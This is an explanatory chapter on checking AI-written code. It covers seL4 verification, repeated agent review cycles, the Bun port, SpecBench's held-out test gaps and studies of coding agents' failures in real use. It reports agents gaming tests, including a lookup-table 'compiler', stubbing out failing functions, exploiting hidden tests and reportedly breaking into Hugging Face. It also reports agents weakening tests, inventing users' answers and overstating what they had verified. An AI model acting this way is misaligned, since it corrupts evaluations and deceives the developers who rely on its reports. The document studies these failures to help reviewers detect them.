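| C code against executable specification | 78 | 144 defects, and 54 changes to make the proof easier |

About half of the 500 changes in the first step fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input and side effects that broke a rule elsewhere in the kernel. The developers made the rest to make the proof easier. The executable specification was close to being a program, so some of the changes could count as corrections to code. Even so, the developers found the deep errors in this step, before they had begun the proof about the C code.

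The 144 defects in the C code were mostly shallow. Programmers had mistyped something, misread the specification, or forgotten to update some code after the specification changed. On one type of processor, for instance, the value 0xFF means no interrupt is waiting. Most of the code used it correctly, but one place checked for a null value instead. Many of these bugs could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found only 16 defects before the proof started in earnest.

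Proving things about the C code also led the developers to revise the specifications. Of the 78 changes, 44 made the proof easier. The other 34 recorded limits of the implementation that users ought to know about, such as the maximum size of certain identifiers. Nobody had needed to mention these limits until somebody built the program, a pattern Swartout and Balzer had described in 1982.

The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to seL4. Changing the kernel also meant repairing its proof. When the developers added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, designing and writing the code took several person-months and adjusting the proof took another 1.5 to 2 person-years.

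### Changing 189 files against a frozen specification

A coding agent can now correct a specification and then the code within days, if its user accepts repeated reviews instead of a proof. Abenhaïm (2026) published detailed logs of one such change in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*.

The program was Abenhaïm's own coding agent, a 717,725-line extension for the editor VS Code. Much of it relied on the rule that a session's panel stays open while the AI generates a response. Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel, reopen it later and find the response still arriving, with nothing lost or repeated. No tests covered this, because the program had never done it. The work went as follows:

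1. The agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, turned the request into a specification that covered 110 files. Abenhaïm skimmed it.
2. In each of 14 cycles, a fresh session compared the specification with the existing source code and corrected the specification. This produced about 85 corrections and extended the plan to 160 files. The last cycle found nothing, and Abenhaïm froze the text.
3. The agent wrote the code in about two hours and 20 minutes. It first refused to start, on the grounds that a partial change would leave the program inconsistent, and then agreed to do the job in three parts. A separate session fixed compilation and unit-test errors in under an hour.
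4. In each of 17 further cycles, a fresh session compared the code with the frozen specification and corrected the code. This produced 116 corrections, and the last two cycles found nothing.
5. Abenhaïm ran the program for the first time.

The new behaviour worked, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs then or in about thirty later sessions. The whole change took three days, affected 189 files and cost $2,430 in model use, and nobody reviewed the code.

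The first 14 cycles compared the specification with existing code, so they could reveal a file that depended on the old rule but was missing from the plan. They were much less able to reveal a mistake about what Abenhaïm wanted. After the release, Abenhaïm revised one interface decision, which required changing a single file and its tests.

Once the specification was frozen, any difference between it and the code counted as an error in the code, so the agent could not make a fault disappear by rewriting the specification. But freezing it also ruled out the kind of discovery that seL4's developers made 78 times while checking their C code. If any of the 116 corrections changed sensible code to match a mistaken sentence in the specification, the mistake would not have been detected in later cycles.

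The evidence has other weaknesses, most of which Abenhaïm acknowledges. It comes from one change to one program, made by the person who wrote the program, built the tool and owns the company that distributes it. Nobody tried the same task with another tool or without the repeated cycles. The same model wrote the code and checked it, although in fresh sessions. An older unit test suite showed no regressions, but it could not test the new behaviour, and the agent wrote the new tests itself. The count of 85 corrections to the specification includes an estimate of about 25, because a technical problem destroyed the records of five cycles. Readers can try the released program but cannot inspect its source code.

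The second review found 12 more things to correct, which shows that a single review of a large change is not enough, even with a strong model.

### When to stop

The numbers of code corrections in Abenhaïm's 17 cycles were

10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0, 0

Cycle 5 turned up only two faults, down from 21 in cycle 4, but stopping there would have left 62 of the 116 corrections unmade. Stopping once the counts levelled off would not have been safe either, because cycles 10 to 14 each turned up three or four faults and cycle 15 turned up ten. Some of the 62 later corrections may have fixed faults that earlier corrections introduced, and the counts do not separate these from faults that were there from the start.

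Abenhaïm's rule was to stop after two cycles in a row with no findings. Suppose one fault remains and each cycle has probability d of finding it. If the cycles are independent, the chance that two of them miss it is

(1 − d)²

With d at 0.9 this is 1%, but with d at 0.5 it is 25%. The cycles are probably not independent, since fresh sessions of one model are likely to overlook some of the same faults. If the model cannot recognise a fault at all, d is zero, and no number of quiet cycles is evidence that the fault is absent. Abenhaïm also applied a weaker rule to the specification, freezing it after only one quiet cycle.

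Many tools avoid the problem by setting a fixed limit on the number of repair rounds. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such limits by running several repair tools for up to ten rounds with three low-cost models. The first three or four rounds produced most of the improvement, and gains fell close to zero soon after rounds five to seven. In a code-translation tool, the first repair raised the number of finished tasks by an average of 31.7%, the second by 1.5% and the tenth not at all. The design of the tool and its feedback affected this pattern more than the choice of model did.

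A limit of four rounds would have been far too low for Abenhaïm. The tasks in Kiecker and colleagues' study were much smaller, and a tool could stop as soon as its automatic checks passed. If a model cannot fix a short function after seeing the same error several times, another round is unlikely to help. In a change to 189 files, each round can cover code that did not get close attention in earlier ones. The right limit therefore depends on the size of the task and on whether new rounds bring new information.

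More rounds can also make a program worse. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, model this with three probabilities. Let b be the probability that the current version is right, α the probability that a repair fixes a wrong version, and β the probability that a repair breaks a right one. The expected gain from one more repair is

(1 − b) × α − b × β

which is positive only while

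b < α ÷ (α + β)

Suppose a repair fixes a wrong program 30% of the time and breaks a right one 10% of the time. Another repair then makes the program more likely to be right only if its current chance of being right is below 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. For example, a repair raises a 60% chance to 66% but lowers a 90% chance to 84%.

This is another reason to rerun old checks. If they catch most harmful repairs and β falls from 10% to 1%, the threshold rises to about 0.97 and continuing is worthwhile for much longer. The problem never arises in counterexample-guided synthesis, because the verifier does not send a correct program back for repair.

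Reviewers that make mistakes are harder to deal with, because the share of programs they approve can rise while the share that are correct falls. Wu and colleagues measured β as high as 0.94 in some experiments. On a deliberately difficult version of a school mathematics benchmark, their stopping rule raised accuracy by 60.6 percentage points compared with always making five repairs, and it made fewer than one repair on average. They argue that counting consecutive passes, as Abenhaïm did, does not reliably show whether repair is still worthwhile. Their model fits Abenhaïm's case only loosely, because it treats a program as either right or wrong, and a large change can contain dozens of separate faults. A developer using their rule must also estimate α and β from examples with known correct answers, which is difficult for a task that nobody has done before.

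### Porting Bun with an existing test suite

Abenhaïm had to rely on repeated reviews because no test could check the new behaviour. The developers of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript, already had suitable tests when they moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026, because they wanted the new version to behave like the old one. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on either version.

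Sumner (2026), who created Bun and supervised its port to Rust, describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and tried the resulting guide on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude then translated 535,496 lines of Zig. For each piece of code, two more copies looked for faults. They saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

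The first complete version did not compile, and at one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Claude suppressed some of them by replacing the affected functions with empty stubs. Sumner responded by changing the instructions, including adding a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The code then had to pass the test suite, which made more than a million checks. Two days after the suite's first full run on the project's servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The suite passed on all six platforms 11 days after the port began. Sumner checked by hand that the tests were running, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

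Even here, a failing test did not always mean that the new code was wrong. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun reported an error instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the file without an error and failed the test. The test needed correcting because the new behavior was better than what it required.

The port used about $165,000 worth of Claude at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, so Sumner is not a neutral source, but the new version is in public use. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely considers the method repeatable for teams that have an extremely robust test suite, an engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how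 well it will work.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Many came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line inside an assertion also updated a list of files. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent leaves it out of the version that users receive, so a feature that reloads edited files sometimes broke. Another regression came from a temporary number that Claude had put in with a comment saying it needed replacing, which limited Bun to keeping track of 270,272 long filenames instead of 8.4 million. Every test passed with the temporary number in place, but real projects later hit the limit.

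## Finding code that passes its checks and misses the intent

A loop that corrects code until its checks pass tends to leave faults that those checks cannot detect, like Bun's limit on long filenames. Suppose a first draft has 20 faults and the checks can detect 15. After the agent fixes those 15, every check passes and five faults remain. The program is much better than the first draft, but running the same checks again will not help anyone find the remaining faults.

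The loop can also do harm if it keeps whichever version passes the most checks, because it will then select a program that handles only the checked cases over an unfinished one that does the job properly. Researchers need held-out tests, which the writer of the code never sees, to measure how often this happens.

### Thirty programs, two test suites each

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build. In the reference versions, the smallest, a parser for the JSON data format, takes about 1,500 lines, and the largest, an operating-system kernel, takes about 110,000. For each task the agent received a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that each covered a single feature. The held-out tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups,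 while a held-out test might do all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and the reference program passes both sets of tests.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

In most settings, the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between the two scores. The gap can mislead if read alone, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

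The worst gaps were larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so some small programs caused trouble and some large ones did not. The number of visible tests also hardly changed with size:

| Size of reference program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
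|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The trend may therefore reflect less thorough testing as much as longer tasks. Zhao and colleagues give a related explanation. As features are added, the possible interactions between them grow much faster than the number of single-feature tests. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

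Models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but every model still had one. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones probably do better. The best agents in TestSuiteBench built programs that passed most of the reference tests, but they worked from unusually detailed specifications.

Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably help. The typical gap never disappeared, and in several settings the worst gaps grew during the search. In an earlier experiment by the same group, agents sped up small pieces of code for graphics chips. The visible score measured how fast the piece ran alone, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole AI model trained with it. The difference between the success rates on the two scores widened from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

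One run on the C compiler task shows how selection can go wrong. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler. Later it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and wrote a "compiler" that recognised each test program and returned its stored output.

| Version | Lines | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |
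| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |

The search procedure kept the version with the better visible score, which was the lookup table.

### Whether the agents were gaming the tests

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking". NIST, the US standards agency, uses that term for unintended solutions that earn a high reward. That definition is broad enough to cover any program that passes the visible tests and fails the held-out ones, whatever the cause. But "hacking" suggests that the agent exploited the tests, which fits the lookup table much better than the usual failure.

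In a more typical case, an agent built a database with separate code for each feature. The grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had introduced, so the program passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate. In a selection of the programs they inspected, deliberate exploits were rare, and failures to combine features or handle unusual cases were far more common.

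A programmer working in good faith could produce the same gap. Suppose any two features work together correctly with probability 0.9. A query that uses four features involves six pairs, and if the pairs fail independently, the query works with probability

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

The program could pass every test of a single feature and still fail 47% of such queries.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests that combine features to the visible suite. If agents neglected combinations only because they weren't rewarded for handling them, this should have closed the gap. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely moved. On those tasks, it is more likely that the agents could not make the features work together.

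The label is even harder to defend for Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers did not work from SpecBench's specification or tests, but tested it on a standard collection of over 900 C programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the extra failures involved invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The compiler accepted these programs when it should have reported an error. The standard collection did not test for this, so the gap reflects an omission in the developers' own tests.

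The user gets a faulty program in either case, but the remedies differ. If an agent exploits the tests, the developer has to put the tests out of its reach. If the agent cannot make features work together, it may need to see some failing combinations, start from a better design, or run on a stronger model.

### Illegitimate passes on long tasks

Agents sometimes exploit tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. The true rate may be higher, because METR can count only the cheating it detects. The 16% figure comes from a risk assessment METR carried out in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta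 and OpenAI.

Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate depended on what METR did with the runs that involved cheating:

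| Treatment of those runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but considered none of these estimates robust. It also warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so these rates may not apply to ordinary projects.

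Cheating on a benchmark can produce useless code, such as a compiler that works only on its test programs, but it does not always do so. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. An AI model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at tasks from SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. This makes the benchmark unreliable as a measure of skill, but a known solution might still be useful to a developer with a bug to fix.

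The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more. Rogero notes that Cursor and another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, generally found that they do, though GPT models were an exception in one case and Claude models in the other. SpecBench suggests the opposite. These results may be compatible, because SpecBench's gap consists largely of features that do not work together. A stronger model should be better at combining features, and it may also be better at finding ways to exploit a test.

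### Settling for less than the requirement

An agent can also miss the intent after understanding the requirement correctly. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe cases where an agent considers an option that meets a requirement, then commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. They call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing something good enough.

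Their example concerns cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. The task was to keep the fields that convert correctly when others fail, and to let the user supply new data for the failures "while preserving structured fields". The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have been right. It instead merged all the new data with the original input, which could overwrite fields that had already converted. It called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" in its reasoning. The resulting program failed two of 69 tests.

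Wang and Zhang distinguish four types of reason. Any of them could lead an agent to leave repeats in the output of the charity's function `shared`:

| Type of reason | What an agent might conclude about `shared` |
|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | "Without repeats" means adding no new ones, so repeats from the first list can stay |
| Narrowed scope | No donor will appear twice in one year, so there is nothing to remove |
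| Lowered standard | Removing repeats that are next to each other is good enough |
| Perceived conflict | The charity wants its records left intact, so the repeats should stay |

The second conclusion is a domain assumption that nobody has checked, like the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it moves along the runway. Wang and Zhang's definition builds on Zave and Jackson's account of requirements. The agent's choice meets the requirement only if one accepts a premise the agent added.

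This makes self-review a weak remedy, because an agent that still accepts the premise will probably approve the choice again. Wang and Zhang's alternative, SATISFIX, intervenes just before the agent writes code. It sends the agent a message, presented as coming from the project's maintainers, in which they say they may revise the task description and ask where the agent decided that a requirement could be handled differently. The agent can then report its choice as advice to the maintainers, without regarding it as a mistake. SATISFIX then sends further messages telling the agent that the description will stay as it is and to check each reported choice against the text before continuing.

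Wang and Zhang compared this with other methods on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Method | Tasks solved, average of four runs | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 44.3% | $0.64 |
| Agent checks its work against a list of requirements | 44.3% | $0.65 |
| Agent criticises and revises its work over several rounds | 46.2% | $2.02 |
| SATISFIX | 50.2% | $0.90 |

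When they asked the same question without casting the agent as an adviser, the benefit disappeared. That comparison used single runs and found a difference of only seven tasks, so it is less certain than the main result. About half the tasks still failed with SATISFIX, so satisficing is clearly not the only problem. METR (2026) found that even Claude Mythos 5, a strong model, occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks.

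An earlier experiment by the SpecBench group gives another reason for caution about self-review. The group told its agents to check their work for signs of reward hacking whenever the visible score reached a new best. This lowered the rate of improvements that existed only in the visible score from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-chip tasks, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

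### Overstated success in real sessions

Benchmarks don't establish what agents tell people in ordinary work. Rogero cites an August 2026 study of this question by Transluce, an AI research lab. Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from its own staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions from open-source developers. A language model looked for claims that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or better tested than the session's record supported. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending untested code to users while describing it as tested. Honest mistakes did not count as severe.

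Transluce found severe overstatement in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In one of them, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and all sixteen attempts returned an empty answer. Each time, the agent made up a specific decision, recorded it as the user's, and saved the list for other agents to follow. The user found out only after noticing that no questions had appeared. Anyone who relies on an agent's questions to settle an ambiguous request should therefore check that the recorded answers are their own.

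In a milder case, a link was missing from a website's menu. The agent found that the code for the link had never gone live, published it, and tested several other functions. It then listed the link under "Verified working", although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. Transluce did not count this as severe, because the user could check the menu at a glance.

The true rate could be higher or lower elsewhere. A second model challenged each severe finding, and Transluce counted only what it could prove from the transcript alone. False impressions that an agent created by omission were harder to detect. The sessions were not a random sample of software work, and different models worked on different projects, so the study's results cannot be used to rank the models.

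### What a reviewer can do

Telling an agent not to cheat may achieve little. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Current models may respond differently, but a reviewer has better options than such instructions.

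One method is to hold back some tests that combine features. For the charity, a single test could read both years' lists, find the donors on both, leave out anyone who has asked not to receive letters, and count the envelopes. SpecBench provides good evidence that such tests reveal faults missed by tests of single features. It does not show that hiding them improves the code, and agents sometimes did better when they could see some combinations. Showing the agent some combined tests and holding back others therefore makes sense.

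A larger set of hidden tests is also more likely to expose a fault. If one realistic use in ten would fail, ten hidden tests chosen at random from realistic uses would all pass about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while thirty would all pass only about 4% of the time. Once the agent has seen a hidden test or a detailed report of how the code failed it, it can tailor the code to that test, so the reviewer needs a new one for the next round.

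The hidden tests must also be somewhere the agent cannot reach, and another folder on the same machine is a poor precaution. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal one task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Rogero describes a far more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

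Someone other than the agent should write the hidden tests, preferably a person who knows how the program will be used. The evidence for this is indirect. In the FrodoKEM project, official test values exposed an error that the agent's own work had missed, and TDD-Agent's code and tests were often wrong together. A second AI system may not be independent enough, since in TestSuiteBench the combined test suites of three agents caught only slightly more faults than the best single suite. A person can also leave out a whole category of input, as the developers of Claude's C Compiler did with invalid programs, so it helps to ask what the program should refuse to do.

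Reviewers should read every change to the existing tests, even if they cannot read all the code. Transluce also found that agents sometimes weakened tests or reviews without permission. A deleted test or loosened condition is usually only a few lines long, so it is quick to spot. This check would not have exposed the lookup-table compiler, which contained answers copied from unmodified tests. Finding that kind of problem requires someone to look at the code. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark, EvilGenie, on which language models detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. On another benchmark, TRACE, GPT-5.2 caught only 63% of the cases. AI reviewers are therefore better used alongside hidden tests than in place of them.

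Finally, a claim that the work is finished should come with evidence. For "all tests pass", the evidence is the command, its output and the version of the code it ran on. In Transluce's cases, the session's record often contradicted the agent's claim or showed that the agent had never run the check. But an agent that invents a user's decisions could also invent test output, so the results should come from a server the agent cannot alter or from the reviewer's own run. Transluce did not test how many false claims this would prevent. It also helps to ask the agent what it did not check. In the case of the missing link, an accurate answer would have been that it had not seen the page.

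## Trying the program in real use

Hidden tests can reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for. When people use a program for their own work, they also notice needs that nobody had stated, such as the charity's one letter per household, and run into false assumptions about the program's surroundings, such as the one about wheels on a wet runway.

Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti (2026), in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce*, describe a project at the University of St. Gallen. Weber, who teaches there and has a background in software engineering, had an AI assistant build a program for grading exams and wrote none of the code by hand. The first version took three working days. A language model compares each student's answer with a marking scheme and proposes a score with reasons. The teacher accepts or overrides the score, and the program keeps a permanent record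 of each decision. Weber used it to grade a real exam with 27 students and 324 answers.

### One requirement, from the lecturer to the test

The assistant drafted everything, including the specifications and tests. Weber approved each specification before the assistant wrote the code, then tried the result on real data, usually within minutes. Nobody reviewed the code line by line. One requirement went through these stages:

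| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder | A lecturer who must be able to defend every grade |
| Requirement | The program never accepts an AI's score by itself |
| User story | If the teacher has taken no action, the program records no score and the question stays pending |
| Instructions to the assistant | Test that no score exists until the teacher acts, and that the program keeps every decision on a question |
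| Tests | No decision exists before an action, and a second decision does not replace the first |
| Record in use | A list of the teacher's decisions on each question |

This went smoothly because Weber knew the requirement on the first day and could state it precisely. Even so, the tests check only that the teacher did something, so they would all pass if a teacher clicked "accept" 324 times without reading any of the answers.

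### What the tests missed

On the third day, the assistant built a report for meetings where students go over their grades. The report passed its tests and had a checkbox for each marking criterion, as specified, but people in the meetings needed feedback they could read. After two revisions, it contained AI-drafted explanations in ordinary prose. Each revision took only minutes, so Weber and colleagues argue that for needs like this one, building a version and reacting to it now takes less work than trying to specify it in advance.

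Four other features had the right specification but still failed in use. Their tests relied on mocks, which return prepared answers in place of a real browser or language model.

| Feature | What went wrong in use | What the tests lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Document preview | A security error appeared instead of the document | A real browser, which blocks this way of embedding a document |
| Text generation | The result was empty | A reply that the model's length limit had cut short |
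| Overwriting saved content | The program destroyed the content | An empty reply from the model |
| Plots in students' notebooks | A plot was too large to send to the model | The real service's size limit |

Mocks are useful because they are fast and free to run. But whoever writes one has to guess how the real component behaves, so a mock is a domain assumption written as code.

The most severe fault, which did not involve a mock, made edits to one exam appear in another. The program assumed that every question had a unique identifier, but different exams reused identifiers. If two exams each have a question called Q1 and the program stores edits under "Q1" alone, changing the question in one exam also changes it in the other. A test that uses only one exam can't detect this. Several hundred tests and an automated check of the interface passed before a person noticed the fault on screen.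 Weber and colleagues give it as an example of a choice that is sound when someone makes it but that a later requirement quietly invalidates.

Moving the program from Weber's computer to a server exposed more assumptions:

- The setup software treated the dollar signs in an encoded password as instructions, so the server rejected the password.
- The list of software to install left out a library that Weber's computer already had. The export screen failed the first time anyone opened it on the server.
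- The server could not download the private code until it had its own access key.
- A host elsewhere in Europe was acceptable for a demonstration with invented data, but real exam data had to stay in Switzerland.

Each problem was small, and Weber wrote down the solutions. A first installation now takes about thirty minutes, and later ones take about five. The last item was not a fault in the software, and no test of the code would have found it.

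### Whether evaluation is now the scarce resource

Weber and colleagues conclude that AI has made code abundant and that evaluation, meaning knowing whether a result is correct and meets the real need, now limits progress. Speeding up coding alone therefore brings smaller and smaller gains.

Their case was unusual because Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading. Weber could therefore judge the assistant's work as soon as it was finished. A team that has to wait two days for a user's opinion should not expect revisions in minutes. But Weber and colleagues point out that evaluation caused trouble even though it took almost no effort, so the effort required cannot have been the only problem.

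Some problems arose because nobody asked for a judgement. On the fifth day, the assistant made a long series of changes without stopping for approval. Only 5 of that day's 39 code commits (saved sets of changes) had a written specification, and 8 changes to the interface had no test. Weber then blocked the assistant from changing the main version of the code directly. Of the next 27 code changes, 26 had a test and 22 had a specification.

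At other times, Weber asked and got bad advice. The assistant argued against gathering the scoring rules in one place, calling it over-engineering, and Weber agreed. When they added a second grading scheme that afternoon, about fifteen screens showed wrong or empty results.

These incidents are good evidence that code that is easy to produce still needs careful judgement. They are weaker evidence that evaluation was the main limit on progress, because Weber and colleagues recorded faults and decisions but did not measure how long each activity took. Weber and colleagues name engineering judgement as a second scarce resource. Recognising a browser restriction or a truncated reply took technical knowledge, and a grading expert without that knowledge might have been stuck.

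Being one's own user also makes other people's needs harder to discover. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which one experienced engineer used coding agents to build a system that makes slides and documents accessible to people with disabilities. The engineer read almost none of the code and relied on automatic checks. When people at other institutions tried the system, they raised requirements that had not come up locally. They also found documents that passed the accessibility checkers but had lost some of their meaning. For example, a checker can confirm that a picture has a description without confirming that it is right. The engineer responded by writing new checks based on the accessibility standard itself.

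### What developers complain about

Two projects cannot show how common such problems are. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories, which developers had made public between September 2024 and April 2026. It counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work in the conversation.

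A language model read each session as a whole and extracted 29,896 possible breakdowns, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the model discarded those that the evidence did not support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked a random sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine. The model then labelled every breakdown, sometimes with more than one type:

| What the agent did | Share of breakdowns |
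|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% |

In one case of misread intent, a developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. Tang and colleagues traced 44.10% of the misreadings to underspecified requests like this. As a share of all breakdowns, that is

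0.2695 × 0.4410 ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. The figure is rough, because the model's labels for causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time. It also combines two situations that a conversation log can't always separate. Some developers knew what they wanted and left it out, so a question from the agent would have helped. Other requests may have involved discoverable requirements, which no question would have drawn out.

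Only 9.33% of the breakdowns had a visible resolution. Of these, 91.49% needed an explicit correction from the developer, 2.99% were corrected by the agent itself, and 5.52% ended with the developer taking over. These figures don't measure how often agents notice their own errors, because the study includes only problems that developers objected to. It would normally miss an error that an agent fixed before anyone complained.

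The table also misses silent rejections, in which a developer deletes the agent's code without comment or repairs it by hand, because these leave no complaint to count. Tang and colleagues expect this to hide small coding errors more than broken instructions, so the table probably understates faulty code.

*SWE-chat* fills part of this gap by tracking which agent-written lines developers commit. An earlier release supplied over a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, so the two sources overlap. In the September 2026 release, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote survived into commits, up from 44.3% in the April release. Developers deleted about 30%, and the agents themselves rewrote most of the rest. The range of projects and agents also changed between releases, so the increase may not be due entirely to better agents.

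Users of Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, interrupted it or pushed back in 50.2% of their prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Users therefore do much of the evaluation after the agent has done the work.

Code can survive into a commit and still be wrong. In sessions where agents wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of their output survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents wrote the code together. The difference may mean that the code was better or that people checked it less carefully. *SWE-chat* also does not include sessions in which the developer gave up and committed nothing, which makes agents look more useful than they are.

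### Who should try the program, and on what data

The first person to try a program should be someone who will do real work with it and can tell a right result from a wrong one. If that person is not the developer, Weber and colleagues suggest pairing the two, although they have not tested whether a pair works as well as one person in both roles. The next should be someone who receives the results, such as a student reading the feedback or a donor opening the letter. After that, a user at another organisation is worth including because their data and habits will be different.

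AI testers can help with the more mechanical part. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, had language models explore 102 AI-written web applications in a real browser and report bugs. Every model scored below 43 on a measure of how well its reports matched the known bugs. But while the researchers were compiling the list of known bugs, AI testers found a substantial number that human testers had missed, so it makes sense to use both.

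AI testers are less help with needs that nobody wrote down. In *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote their own test lists from the original request for an application. The lists covered about 80% of the functions on a human-written list, but only 40% to 54% of the unstated rules, such as not letting two people book the same room at the same time. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may think of more rules, but they would still have to guess what a particular lecturer wants to show a student.

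The data should be real, or copied closely from real cases, and should come from more than one source. For the grading program, that would mean at least two exams, some handwritten answers and a notebook with a large plot. The trial should also use the browser, language model and server that people will use later. Private data needs protection even in a trial. Weber kept students' names out of what the program sent to the language model, and put only sample data on the demonstration server.

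If an action is hard to undo, the trial should stop just before it. The charity could produce letters for its entire donor list and have staff look through them before posting any. Sorting them by address would put a couple's two letters next to each other, where staff would probably notice them. For aircraft brakes, the equivalent is a simulator or a wet test track.

### Turning a finding into a check

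Whoever finds a problem should write down what they did, which data and version they used, what happened and what they expected. Facts are more useful than a diagnosis at this stage. For example, *WatchPoint* (2026), a tool that reports a web page's behaviour to a coding agent, gives the agent the layout setting from the browser rather than a judgment that the layout looks wrong.

Someone then has to decide whether the code, the specification, a domain assumption or the requirement was at fault, because that determines what to check. Checks like these would suit the St. Gallen findings:

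| Finding | What was at fault | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that was no use in meetings | The requirement | A teacher and a student read a sample report |
| Blocked document preview | An assumption about the browser | Open a document in a real browser before each release |
| Saved content lost after an empty reply | An assumption about the language model | Simulate an empty reply and confirm that the content is still there |
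| Edits that spread between exams | An assumption about identifiers | Load two exams that share a question identifier, edit one and compare the other |
| Missing library on the server | An assumption about the server | Install the program on an empty machine and open every screen |

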